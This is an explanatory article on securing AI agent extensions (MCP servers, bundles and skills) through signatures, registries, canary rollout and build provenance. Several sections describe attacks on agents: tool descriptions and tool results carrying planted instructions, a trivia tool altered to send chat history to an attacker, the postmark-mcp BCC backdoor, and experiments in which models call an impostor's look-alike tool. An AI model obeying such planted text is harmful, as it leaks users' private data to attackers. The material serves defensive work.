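# Signed extension packages for AI agent tools: provenance, software bills of materials, canary releases and rollback

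## What an agent extension is and how a bad one does harm

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching files or sending messages, inside an application called the host. The host comes with a limited set of actions. Much of what an agent can do at a given company, such as read its mailboxes or update its customer database, comes from extensions, which are installable third-party additions that give the agent new instructions or actions. An extension works with the agent's access to files, accounts and networks, so a company that installs one gives that access to something a third party wrote. Distributors of ordinary software have faced the same problem for decades, and organisations now apply their methods to agents by checking signatures, asking for build records, listing a package's components, releasing new versions in stages and keeping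 a way to withdraw a bad one.

Many extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its software development kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

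### Servers, adapters, bundles and skills

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the protocol. It is often a small script in JavaScript or Python plus the libraries it depends on. When the host connects, it requests the list of tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each, with a name, a plain-language description and a format for the inputs. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a tool named get_weather whose only required input is a location. As *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes, the host adds the descriptions to the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next step, and runs whatever calls the model selects. If the user asks about New York, the model outputs a call to get_weather with "New York" as the input, the server's code runs, and the result goes back into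 the context. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but it leaves the choice of tool to the model. It also lets a server change its list of tools over time.

A local server runs on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers have the same privileges as the host's client software, which usually means access to everything the user can open. The document recommends running them in a sandbox, and it requires hosts that offer one-click setup to show the exact start-up command and get approval before running it. A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and the host reaches it over the internet. It can't directly access the user's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends, and its operator can replace the code without the user installing anything.

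An adapter, or connector, is an extension that links the agent to an outside service such as email or a database. It is often an MCP server, local or remote. Unlike other extensions, it needs a credential for the service, so a local adapter has both the user's rights on the machine and the account's rights at the service.

Anthropic defines its MCP Bundle format (.mcpb) as a zip archive containing a local server, all its dependencies and a manifest.json file, which describes what the bundle does, how to run it and what settings it needs. The user double-clicks the file, reviews the permissions and fills in the settings. According to Anthropic's announcement of the format, the Claude desktop application stores any API key among them in the operating system's keychain, then passes it to the server as an argument or environment variable. The keychain protects the key on disk, but the server's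 code can read it whenever it runs. The same announcement listed automatic updates among the security safeguards, but they would deliver a backdoor as quickly as they deliver a fix.

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task. The format, set out in Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in free text. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The host loads a skill in steps:

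- At start-up it loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).
- When a task seems to match, it loads the whole of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
- It loads the scripts and other files only if the task calls for them.

A skill that only supplies instructions runs no program of its own. The agent reads the instructions and acts on them with its own tools, so in practice the skill has the agent's permissions. An experimental field in SKILL.md lets a skill's author list tools, including shell commands, as pre-approved.

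### Harm through code and harm through text

Harm through code is familiar from ordinary software, and it doesn't require a dishonest author. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in Anthropic's official server for git, the version-control program. Before version 2025.12.17, the server passed inputs from the agent into git commands without cleaning them. Anyone who could influence those inputs, for instance by planting text where the agent would read it, could run commands with the server's privileges, which typically include access to a developer's files and credentials. The second flaw was that the server didn't restrict its operations to the one repository the user had assigned to it.

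Text is the less familiar route to harm. The model reads a tool description as trusted context, so a maliciously worded description can steer it (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Securing the AI Agent*, 2026). *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case disclosed by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a tool named get_fact_of_the_day appeared to deliver harmless trivia, but an altered version sent the user's chat history to a phone number the attacker controlled. Tool results can also carry instructions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) demonstrated this with a remote server that returned malicious instructions worded as company policy. In a skill, according to *MalSkillBench* (2026), harmful content can be in the scripts, the written instructions, or the metadata, where it biases the agent towards choosing that skill.

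These attacks work because language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in other text. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge this in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog and explain why the protocol's own risk labels give little protection. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Hosts must therefore distrust labels from untrusted servers, yet most hosts trust every server the user has installed equally, so safety depends almost entirely on the decision to install.

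The post also discusses programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate outward. The maintainers worry that users give an agent all three by combining several servers in one session. An email adapter provides all three by itself, since an inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the adapter can send messages.

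In measurements so far, malicious extensions are a small share of those available. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector over about 150,000 skills from seven public registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, or about one in 375 of those scanned. The 400 is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the skills that the detector passed. Of the confirmed cases, 89.8% involved data theft, and 262 were in three registries that already had security mechanisms. A separate scan of the ClawHub marketplace, in *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), confirmed 76 malicious skills and found that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors.

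### Digests, keys, signatures and certificates

If names are that easy to get, a company needs a more reliable way to identify a package. A digest is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a widely used formula, always produces 256 bits, however large the file. Changing any byte gives a completely different result. For example, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest. A digest can therefore identify one exact version of a package, called a release, whereas the same name and version number could be attached to different bytes.

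A digest doesn't show who made the file, but a signature can. To sign the file, the publisher generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The signature is a value computed from the digest with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible if the scheme is sound.

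The checker still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate links a public key to a name, normally until a stated date, and is signed by an organisation the checker already trusts.

These methods work on any bytes, so they cover a SKILL.md file as well as a program. They can't verify a remote server's code, because the customer never receives it. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed those bytes, and that person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key.

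### The postmark-mcp case

In 2025, ActiveCampaign's email delivery service, Postmark, had an MCP server on GitHub named postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the service. Postmark had not published the server on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, so the name was free there. The Hacker News reported that a user named phanpak, who maintained 31 other packages, uploaded a copy of Postmark's code to npm under that name on 15 September 2025.

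Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as the original did. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line, which the security company Koi found at line 231. It made the email function put an address at the domain giftshop.club in the BCC field, so a hidden copy of every message went there. The agent called the same tool with the same inputs and received the same report of success. Nothing would have looked odd to the model or to a person approving each call, because the server's own code added the extra recipient after the call.

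Koi's automated risk engine flagged the change in behaviour at 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the line. They contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Snyk, another security company, dates the last version, 1.0.18, to 17 September and found the package gone by 25 September. OSV published a malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the next day. The deletion prevented new installations but did not affect existing ones, as SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* noted, so installed copies went on leaking mail until their owners removed them.

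The scale is uncertain and probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen messages daily. Koi described this as a guess, and a download does not mean that an organisation was sending live mail through the tool. A product director at ReversingLabs thought the attack might have been only a test, since the genuine GitHub project had just two stars.

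Accounts also differ on who did it. Koi described a real software engineer in Paris with a respectable record, who turned on his users for unknown reasons. Postmark described a malicious actor who impersonated the company and built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor. NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) stated that the publisher's account had been compromised, which would make the engineer a victim.

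The evidence leans against a compromised account. Koi found that giftshop.club appeared to be another of the developer's own projects, and the package disappeared after Koi wrote to him. NopalCyber's advisory is inconsistent on this point, since it describes the account behind every release as attacker-controlled but says the author deleted the package. Snyk's dates make it more likely that the developer planned the attack from the start than that he turned malicious later. Koi warned of tools that behave well for months, but this one was clean for only about two days. None of this is proof, and the developer never gave his side. The difference matters less to a customer than it seems, because a signature made with the publisher's key would have been valid on version 1.0.16 whether the publisher or a thief used the key.

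### A company with 2,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents that read and send mail through version 2.4.0 of the same third-party email adapter, and version 2.4.1 has just been released. If every host updates automatically and 2.4.1 contains a line like the one in postmark-mcp, then at 20 messages per agent per day the attacker receives 40,000 messages a day. The total reaches 320,000 over eight days, the time between the release of postmark-mcp 1.0.16 and the date by which Snyk found the package gone. But if 2.4.1 instead fixes a flaw like those in the git server, staying on 2.4.0 leaves all 2,000 agents exposed.

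The company has seven questions to answer, in this order:

1. Who published 2.4.1? The name is weak evidence. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* found two unofficial Slack servers on PyPI, the Python registry, at a time when Slack had no official one.
2. How did the publisher build it? Public source code may differ from the package that people install. Anyone who had read Postmark's GitHub repository would have found no BCC line.
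3. What is in it? The adapter brings along libraries by other authors, as well as the tool definitions that the model will read.
4. Should the company admit it, and with what permissions? Someone has to set the rules for this before the release arrives, or the update setting decides by default.
5. What credentials can it reach? A bad release that can read the mail account's key can copy it, and the copy keeps working after the company has removed the adapter.
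6. How widely should it go out at first? A hidden copy of every message from 20 agents is a much smaller loss than the same from 2,000.
7. How can the company withdraw it? Deletion from the registry won't clean the company's machines. It needs to know which agents run 2.4.1, have a trusted copy of 2.4.0 to put back, and be able to cancel any credential that 2.4.1 could have read.

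## Signing a package and checking who signed it

Anyone could have typed the publisher's name on version 2.4.1 of the email adapter. A signature is much harder to fake, provided the company already knows whose signature to expect. The publisher carries out the first four steps below, and the company does the other three.

1. Fix the file set. The publisher decides which files make up the release, because the signature will protect only those.
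2. Compute the digests. An archive needs one. For a folder, the publisher's tool computes a digest for each file and lists it with the file's path, so that a missing or added file shows up as well as an altered one.
3. Sign the digest, or the list of digests, with the private key.
4. Publish the release, the signature and the certificate, and state somewhere else, such as the publisher's main website, which signer customers should expect.
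5. Check the digest. The company computes it afresh from its own copy and compares it with the signed one.
6. Check the signature. The company confirms that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, and that the certificate was in date when the publisher signed.
7. Check the publisher. The company compares the signer with an identity that it wrote down in advance.

The first step is to build the MCP bundle with the command mcpb pack, which by default leaves out logs, version-control folders and files named .env.local, according to Anthropic's *MCPB CLI Documentation*. The default list doesn't include plain .env files, where developers often keep API keys. A publisher who forgets to exclude such a file will sign the keys and ship them to every customer.

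### A valid signature from a stranger

An impostor can pass the checks in steps 5 and 6. Making a key pair takes seconds, and a self-signed certificate (one signed with its own key, not by an outside authority) can contain any name. If phanpak had signed postmark-mcp 1.0.16 with a self-signed certificate in Postmark's name, the digest would have matched, the signature would have been valid and the name would have looked right. Only checking Postmark's own announcements would have exposed the package, because Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm.

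Registry signatures don't fill this gap. npm signs the packages it distributes, and GitHub's *A new npm `audit signatures` command to verify npm package integrity* (2022) introduced a command that checks those signatures and reports missing or invalid ones. The check shows that a package came from npm unaltered, which was also true of the malicious postmark-mcp.

The company therefore needs to get the expected identity from a source other than the download. CloudBees, a software delivery company, publishes a public key on the download page for its MCP server, next to the command that uses it. This protects against a corrupted or swapped file, but not against someone who takes over the page and replaces the program, signature and key together. A customer can reduce that risk by confirming the key once through another channel, then storing it and using the stored copy for later checks. If version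 2.4.1 has a different signer from 2.4.0, the company should find out why before installing it.

A verifier also needs a rule for missing signatures, because an attacker who can't forge a signature can remove it, and many systems treat an unsigned file as one that predates signing. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes signature checks that the company's engineers built for agent cards, the documents that describe AI agents to each other. The software starts in an audit mode, which logs failures and blocks nothing. In enforcement mode it blocks cards whose signature fails but still accepts unsigned cards, so that teams can migrate gradually. That is sensible for a few months, but as long as unsigned cards are accepted, an attacker who can replace a card can get a forged one accepted by leaving out the signature.

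The timing of the company's check also matters. Anthropic lets administrators restrict Claude Desktop to an approved list of extensions, but warns that the list doesn't guard against someone altering an extension's files after installation. A host that verifies the installed files each time it loads them will catch such changes, which checking only the download would miss, but it will take slightly longer to start.

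### Signatures inside MCP bundles

The mcpb sign command appends a signature to the bundle's zip file, between two text markers. The signature covers everything before it, including the server's code, its libraries and the manifest. The publisher can use a certificate from a recognised certificate authority, which Anthropic recommends for production, or a self-signed one for development. An unsigned bundle is still valid, and the mcpb unsign command removes a signature.

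The protection then depends on whether the host refuses unsigned bundles, and by default it may not. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* describes a setting that makes Claude Desktop refuse to install unsigned bundles, in the edition that companies run with their own model provider. The setting is off unless an administrator turns it on. Even then, the application doesn't check bundles that come inside a plugin, a larger package that can combine skills, servers and other additions. This exception is becoming more important because Anthropic no longer accepts bundles in its public directory and tells developers to put local servers inside plugins instead.

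The official checking command, mcpb verify, reported "Extension is not signed" for every signed bundle. In *fix*, a code change from March 2026, the project collaborator bryan-anthropic traced the fault to a cryptography library whose verification function had never been written. The function always raised an error, which mcpb treated as a missing signature. The project's automated test never caught the fault because it accepted either "self-signed" or "unsigned" as correct.

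The collaborator closed that change without merging it, in favour of an earlier one by another contributor. On 2 June 2026 a third developer was still describing the same defect and offering another fix. depscope's *@anthropic-ai/mcpb* listed 2.1.2 as the newest version that month, and Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/mcpb vulnerabilities* dates 2.1.2 to 4 December 2025, before any of this. A company that relies on the command should test its own copy first. It can sign a harmless bundle with the self-signed option and run mcpb verify on it. If the result is "not signed", the defect is still there. If the command detects the signature, the company should change one byte of the bundle and confirm that verification now fails.

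Although the defect never made a forged signature look valid, it is harmful because people learn to ignore a check that always fails. StackQL, a publisher that distributes its MCP server as bundles, had its release script treat the result as advisory and confirm only that a signature block was present, which anyone can append. StackQL shipped its bundles unsigned for a different reason. Its production key is on a hardware token, which is safer than a file on disk, but it can't be exported, and the official tool's mcpb sign command needs the key in a file.

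Large companies that sign through separate key-protection systems also had trouble. Those systems added the signature without updating a length field in the zip file, so Claude Desktop rejected the result as damaged. *feat* (bryan-anthropic, 2026), a second proposal from March, showed that correcting two bytes made a signed bundle from the design-software company Autodesk installable. It also compared other zip-based formats. Android and Chrome put the signature before the parts that a zip reader needs to find at the end of the file, and the code editor VS Code keeps it in a separate file. A later proposal reserved space for the signature before signing, and the developers plan a second version of the format.

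In the meantime, many publishers and hosts rely on digests alone. StackQL publishes a SHA-256 digest with each bundle. The same edition of Claude Desktop can fetch plugins from a company's own web server, where a catalogue file gives a digest for each archive. The application checks each archive against its digest before unpacking, and if one fails, it installs nothing from that fetch. Checking against a digest that the company has reviewed and stored allows only one exact release. But a digest stored on the same server as the file gives no protection against whoever controls that server.

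### A signature over a whole skill folder

An attacker could leave a skill's SKILL.md alone and change a script in a subfolder, so NVIDIA signs the whole folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a separate signature file, skill.oms.sig, which sits at the top of the folder and covers everything else in it. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, which designed it for signing AI models. Strict verification fails if any file has been changed or added. The verifier can be set to ignore added files, but NVIDIA advises against this in production without a documented reason. The advice is sound, because an added text file can be enough to redirect an agent.

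NVIDIA staff scan the complete folder, resolve or accept the findings, and fill in a descriptive card before signing the exact folder they will publish. If they signed before the review, any correction would invalidate the signature. NVIDIA also tells customers that signing "does not prove a skill is safe."

Checking a signature depends on an NVIDIA certificate, which customers download from the main branch of the company's skills repository on GitHub. This is a milder form of the CloudBees problem, because someone who could write to that repository might replace the certificate before customers download it. A company with many agents should download the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA and distribute its own copy, instead of having each machine download the current one from GitHub.

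Some security tools break these signatures. Claude Desktop has an optional scanner, in beta, for skills that users create or upload. When a skill passes the scan, the application replaces some characters in its text files, such as Windows line endings and curly quotation marks, so that the saved text matches the text the model scanned. Anthropic notes that a changed file will no longer match a stored hash. One curly quote in SKILL.md would therefore make a signature over the whole folder fail. The application keeps no copy of the original, so the company has to verify the signature before uploading the skill, or deliver the skill in a plugin, which the application does not scan or alter.

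### Package identity on Windows

Each Windows machine has a registry where agents can find MCP servers. The simplest way to register a server is to package its application as MSIX, the Windows format for application packages. Windows normally installs an MSIX package only if it is signed with a certificate that the machine trusts, and the publisher named in the package must match the one in the certificate. The signature covers the files in the package. An application in this format has what Microsoft calls package identity, and Windows adds its server to the registry when the user installs the application and removes the server when the user uninstalls it.

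Windows restricts servers that lack this identity. An installer can add an MCP bundle directly, but according to Microsoft, such a bundle can't run in the contained environment that Windows uses for agents' servers. Agents also can't reach it through the registry unless the user turns on the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting. This seems a better design than a warning box because it gives publishers a reason to sign. The weak point is that any installer can prompt the user to turn on the setting.

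For older programs, Microsoft also offers a small MSIX package that refers to program files stored elsewhere. This gives the program an identity, but the signature covers only what is inside the package. A company that relies on Windows to detect altered files should ask which kind of package it has.

### Sigstore and keys that last minutes

All the methods so far leave the publisher with a private key to guard for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to a login. In Red Hat's account, the steps run as follows when the publisher builds software with GitHub's automated workflows:

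1. The workflow gets a token from GitHub, a short-lived statement of which repository and workflow is running.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new signing key to that workflow. The certificate is valid for minutes.
3. The workflow signs the file.
4. Rekor, a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete, records the signature and the certificate.
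5. The workflow throws the private key away.

The certificate is valid for only a few minutes and expires long before any customer sees it, so the customer relies on the log, which shows that the package was signed while the certificate was valid. A publisher can also search the log for signatures in its name that it never made.

To verify a package, the customer's software checks the signature against the certificate, checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, and looks for the entry in Rekor. It then compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow. Skipping that comparison would be a serious mistake with Sigstore, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine certificate for their own repository. *Release Verification*, the software vendor Batoi's instructions for its MCP auditing tool, tells customers to check both the workflow's identity and the service that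 confirmed it.

As Red Hat writes, a publisher using Sigstore has no signing key to rotate or leak. But an attacker who can change the publisher's workflow, or log in as someone who can, will still get valid signatures, so the publisher has to protect the account and the repository instead.

### Replacing and revoking keys

| Format | Where trust starts | How the publisher changes keys | How customers stop trusting a stolen key |
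|---|---|---|---|
| MCP bundle | A certificate authority that the operating system trusts. A self-signed certificate has no outside backing | Gets a new certificate. Customers who stored the old fingerprint must update it | Anthropic's documentation gives no procedure |
| NVIDIA skill | The certificate that NVIDIA publishes | Can issue a new signing certificate under the same root. A new root means a new file for every customer | NVIDIA's instructions give no procedure |
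| Windows MSIX | A certificate authority that the machine trusts | Gets a new certificate in the same publisher name | The authority revokes the certificate |
| Sigstore | Sigstore's own root certificates, and the login service | Uses a new key for every signature | There is no lasting key. Customers stop accepting the workflow's identity, or block particular digests |

The two formats made specifically for agents are weakest in the last column. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing key, customers following the published instructions would keep accepting skills signed by the thief until NVIDIA found another way to reach them. A company can partly make up for this by keeping its own list of refused certificates and digests and making sure its installer checks it.

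Signature checks can also fail because a key has expired, even without an attack. Coder, a maker of remote development environments, built a public key into its VS Code extension so that the extension could check the company's command-line program before running it. The key expired, and verification then failed for all users of versions 1.10.0 to 1.12.0. Coder (2026) fixed this in version 1.12.1 on 23 January and suggested that users who couldn't update disable the signature check. Shipping the new key alongside the old one well before the old one expires prevents this problem.

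### What the official MCP Registry checks

A customer who has never dealt with a publisher has no stored key to compare. They can start with the official MCP Registry, which was still in preview in July 2026. It describes servers and links to their packages, which are hosted on npm, PyPI, GitHub and similar sites.

Before publishing an entry, the Registry checks that the publisher controls the namespace, the first part of the server's name. The Registry's introduction, reproduced on pkg.go.dev, gives two examples. To publish io.github.domdomegg/my-cool-mcp, the publisher must log in to GitHub as domdomegg or run a workflow in that user's repositories. To publish me.adamjones/my-cool-mcp, the publisher must prove control of the domain adamjones.me.

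The Registry also checks that the package belongs with the entry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* describes the method for each kind of package. An npm package must include the server's full name in its package.json. A Python package must include the name in its README, where it can be in a hidden comment, and a container image must include it in a label. Only someone who can publish the package can add the name, so a stranger can't list another developer's package as their own.

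MCP bundles get a weaker check. The file must be in a GitHub or GitLab release, its address must contain the letters "mcp", and the entry must include the file's SHA-256 digest. The Registry leaves it to the host to compare that digest with the file before installation, and a host that skipped the comparison would install whatever was at the address. An entry with a wrong digest can also go live and then fail on every customer's machine, and StackQL warns its staff about this. If they rebuild a bundle after publishing the entry, the old digest no longer matches, and they have to publish a new version because the Registry refuses duplicate version numbers.

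For other kinds of package, the entry does not have to contain a digest. It can refer to a container image by a tag such as 1.0.0, which the image's publisher can later reassign to different contents. The format also accepts a digest in place of the tag, and a careful customer would insist on one.

These checks would have helped a little with postmark-mcp. The uploader couldn't have used the namespace com.postmarkapp, which requires control of Postmark's domain. But he could have registered io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp, put that name in his npm package and passed every check without falsifying anything, so the customer would still have had to notice that phanpak is not Postmark.

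None of these checks examines what the code does. Model Context Protocol's charter for the group that runs the Registry lists moderation tools and community flagging among the group's tasks. According to the Registry's documentation, downstream registries may add their own validation. Several of them copy entries automatically, within hours to a day according to StackQL. An entry listed in four directories may therefore have been checked only once, for who owned the name, so a customer should ask each directory what checks it added.

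### Tying tool definitions to a publisher

A package signature covers files, but the model reads tool definitions, which a local server can generate as it runs or fetch from the internet. With a remote server, the customer has no package to verify. In either case, the model may read a different definition from the one an administrator approved. The altered get_fact_of_the_day tool shows what such a change can do.

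One proposed answer is a signed tool manifest. The publisher puts the names, descriptions and input formats of all the server's tools in one document, converts it to a standard form and signs it. The standard form is needed because software can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, and either would change the digest. The host converts the definitions it receives to the same form, checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the expected publisher. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* describes one project that works this way. Before starting a server, the project's software checks the signature on the manifest and scans for known kinds of attack. The administrator chooses whether a failure blocks the server or only produces a warning.

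The company should also store the digest of the definitions it approved. A publisher can change a description and validly sign the new version, so checking the signature alone would not catch the change. Comparing the new definitions with the stored digest would, and for a remote server this may be the only warning the company gets. The host can then hold the change until someone has read it.

Neither measure would have caught the backdoor in postmark-mcp, because it was in the server's code. The manifest could have stayed unchanged and correctly signed while the server copied every email.

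### When two servers offer the same tool

Identity matters most when an agent is connected to several servers at once. MCP requires a tool's name to be unique within its server, but it doesn't require the host to identify the tool's publisher. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how models behave as a result in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. They use the term "provider misbinding" for cases where the user wants a tool from one provider and the model calls an attacker's tool instead.

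They set up a legitimate server with one tool, data_fetch_and_store, which fetches a dataset and saves it. A second server, under the attacker's control, offered one competing tool. The attacker couldn't touch the host, the model or the legitimate server, and could only choose how to present its own tool. The experiment varied three features of that tool:

- The name was either identical to the legitimate one or unrelated.
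- The description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims such as "enterprise-approved" or "officially verified".
- The input format either accepted the same inputs as the legitimate tool or didn't.

This 2×3×2 design gives twelve combinations. For each one, five models received ten differently worded requests for the same task, five times each. That makes 50 trials per model for each combination, and 3,000 in all. The table gives the results for four of the combinations. The first figure in each cell is the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is the share in which it asked the user to clarify. In the remaining trials it chose the legitimate tool.

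| Model | Same name only | Same name and description, different inputs | Same name, description and inputs | Unrelated name, "approved" description, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 22% | 6% / 94% | 0% / 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% / 20% | 0% / 46% | 84% / 16% | 42% / 56% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 20% / 0% |
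| DeepSeek V3 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

Copying only a tool's name has very little effect on which tool a model chooses. When the attacker copied everything, none of the five models chose the legitimate tool in any of the 250 trials, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Copying the input format had the largest effect. When the name and description were already copied, matching the inputs raised the average rate of wrong choices from zero to 78%.

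A model that guessed between two identical tools would pick the attacker's about half the time. Three models picked it 100% of the time, which suggests that something other than chance determined their choice, perhaps the order in which the host listed the tools. The experiment didn't treat order as a factor. With the order reversed, the same models might have chosen the legitimate tool every time without being any better at identifying the provider. The result is good evidence that these models can't identify a provider from a tool's description, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed in practice.

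Exact name collisions can't explain the results in the last column of the table, because there the two tools had different names and descriptions. A host could prevent such collisions by putting the server's name in front of every tool's name, but that wouldn't stop a model from preferring a tool that its publisher describes as officially verified. The rates depend on wording. When the researchers repeated this combination with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4's rate of wrong choices rose from 4% to about 25%, though with one of the names it was zero.

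Letting the attacker offer ten tools instead of one had mixed effects. When the attacker's tools had the same name and inputs but an unrelated description, the rate rose from 40% to 100% for Qwen3.7 Max and fell from 28% to zero for DeepSeek V3. All these results come from one task on a test system, so the percentages may not carry over to email or payments.

Claude Sonnet 5 did best at avoiding the attacker, by asking the user which tool to use. Asking is much better than silently making a mistake, but the user can't choose between two tools that look the same any better than the model can unless the host shows who published each one. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that the host has to establish the provider's identity itself, using, for example, signed manifests, fixed identifiers and digests of the input formats. For the company with 2,000 agents, that means approving the email adapter's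 sending tool only as coming from one verified publisher. If another server later offers a tool with the same name, the host should not apply the earlier approval to it.

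## Recording and checking how a package was built

A signature ties version 2.4.1 of the email adapter to a publisher, but it doesn't show what source code went into the package. A publisher can keep clean code on GitHub, build something different on a laptop and sign the result. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of the source code and build process that produced a release. A customer can use it to trace the package back to the exact commit in the public repository.

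### The fields of a provenance attestation

The fields use terms from Git, which most open-source projects use to store their code. A commit is one saved state of the code. A branch is a line of development that moves forward as people add commits, and a tag is a name, such as v2.4.1, for a single commit. Many repositories also contain a workflow file, which lists the steps that a build service such as GitHub Actions follows to test, build and publish the package.

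Attestations usually follow in-toto, an open format for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the file by its digest, and a predicate, which holds the information about it. For builds, the usual predicate comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification now at version 1.2. If an invented publisher called examplemail built the adapter on GitHub, the main fields would look like this:

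| Field | Value for adapter 2.4.1 | What a customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The package name and its digest | Which exact file the statement covers |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | How to read the rest |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | What the parameters below mean |
| External parameters | Repository examplemail/adapter, workflow file release.yml, tag v2.4.1 | What the person who started the build could choose |
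| Resolved dependencies | The commit's own digest | The exact source code |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build machines | Who ran the build |
| Invocation | The number of the run | Where to find the build log |

The commit is the most useful field for a reviewer, who can compare the commits behind 2.4.0 and 2.4.1 and read only what changed.

VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*, part of a guide to the build tool Bazel, notes that the predicate type is still version 1 under SLSA 1.2, so a checker shouldn't require the two numbers to match. The guide also warns against treating the format as evidence in itself, because anyone can fill in the fields, and they are only as reliable as the system that filled them in.

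An attestation can cover any package that has a digest, such as an npm package, an MCP bundle or an archive of a skill folder. Like a signature, it is of little use to the customer of a remote server.

### The SLSA build levels

How hard it is to forge an attestation depends on the build service. The overview of SLSA's *Build* track sorts builds into four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What forging the provenance takes |
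|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | There is no provenance to forge |
| L1 | A consistent build process, with provenance that may be incomplete or unsigned | Almost no effort |
| L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one |
| L3 | A hosted service that also stops runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the publisher's build steps | Exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers |

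L1 helps against mistakes, such as building from a commit that never reached the public repository. L2 is the first level that offers real protection against an attacker who alters the package after the build.

Each customer decides a package's level using its own list of recognised builders and the highest level at which it trusts each one. Any builder missing from the list counts as L1. Two careful customers can therefore assign different levels to the same package, whatever level the publisher announces.

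Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track to cover how changes get into the repository, which the build levels don't address. The track's second level concerns the history of changes, and its third requires continuous enforcement of technical controls on them.

No SLSA level protects against a malicious publisher. SLSA explicitly excludes that problem and code quality, and it rates each package separately from its dependencies. But provenance can make a dishonest publisher easier to catch. If the uploader of postmark-mcp had built version 1.0.16 on a hosted service, the attestation would have listed his own repository instead of Postmark's, and he would probably have put the BCC line in public source code. Without provenance, he could add the line to the package and leave it out of the public source.

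### A check for adapter 2.4.1

The company has to decide which values it expects before it looks at the attestation. The verification guide in SLSA's *Build* track describes three sources for these values. The customer can accept the first version and compare later ones with it, an approach called trust on first use. The publisher can state the values through an authenticated channel. Or the package's name can be the address of the repository, as in the Go programming language. For the adapter, the company could take the values from version 2.4.0 and confirm them once on the publisher's main website, since trust on first use doesn't help if 2.4.0 was already bad.

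The check then runs as follows:

1. Presence. Fetch the attestation for 2.4.1. If there is none and 2.4.0 had one, stop and ask the publisher why.
2. Signature. Verify it, and confirm that the certificate comes from an authority on the company's list. With Sigstore, this includes looking for the entry in the public log.
3. Digest. Compute the digest of the downloaded file and compare it with the subject. Otherwise an attacker could attach a genuine attestation for another file.
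4. Format. Confirm that the predicate type and build type are the expected ones, because the same parameter could mean something else under another build type.
5. Builder. Look it up in the company's list, and reject the release if its level is too low.
6. Repository. Require exactly examplemail/adapter. A fork, which is someone else's copy of the repository, has a different owner in its name.
7. Workflow file. Require release.yml. A repository often has other workflows, for testing or labelling, and the publisher may guard them less carefully.
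8. Branch or tag. Require the tag v2.4.1, and confirm that its commit is also on the project's main branch.
9. Everything else. Reject the release if the external parameters contain anything the company doesn't recognise.

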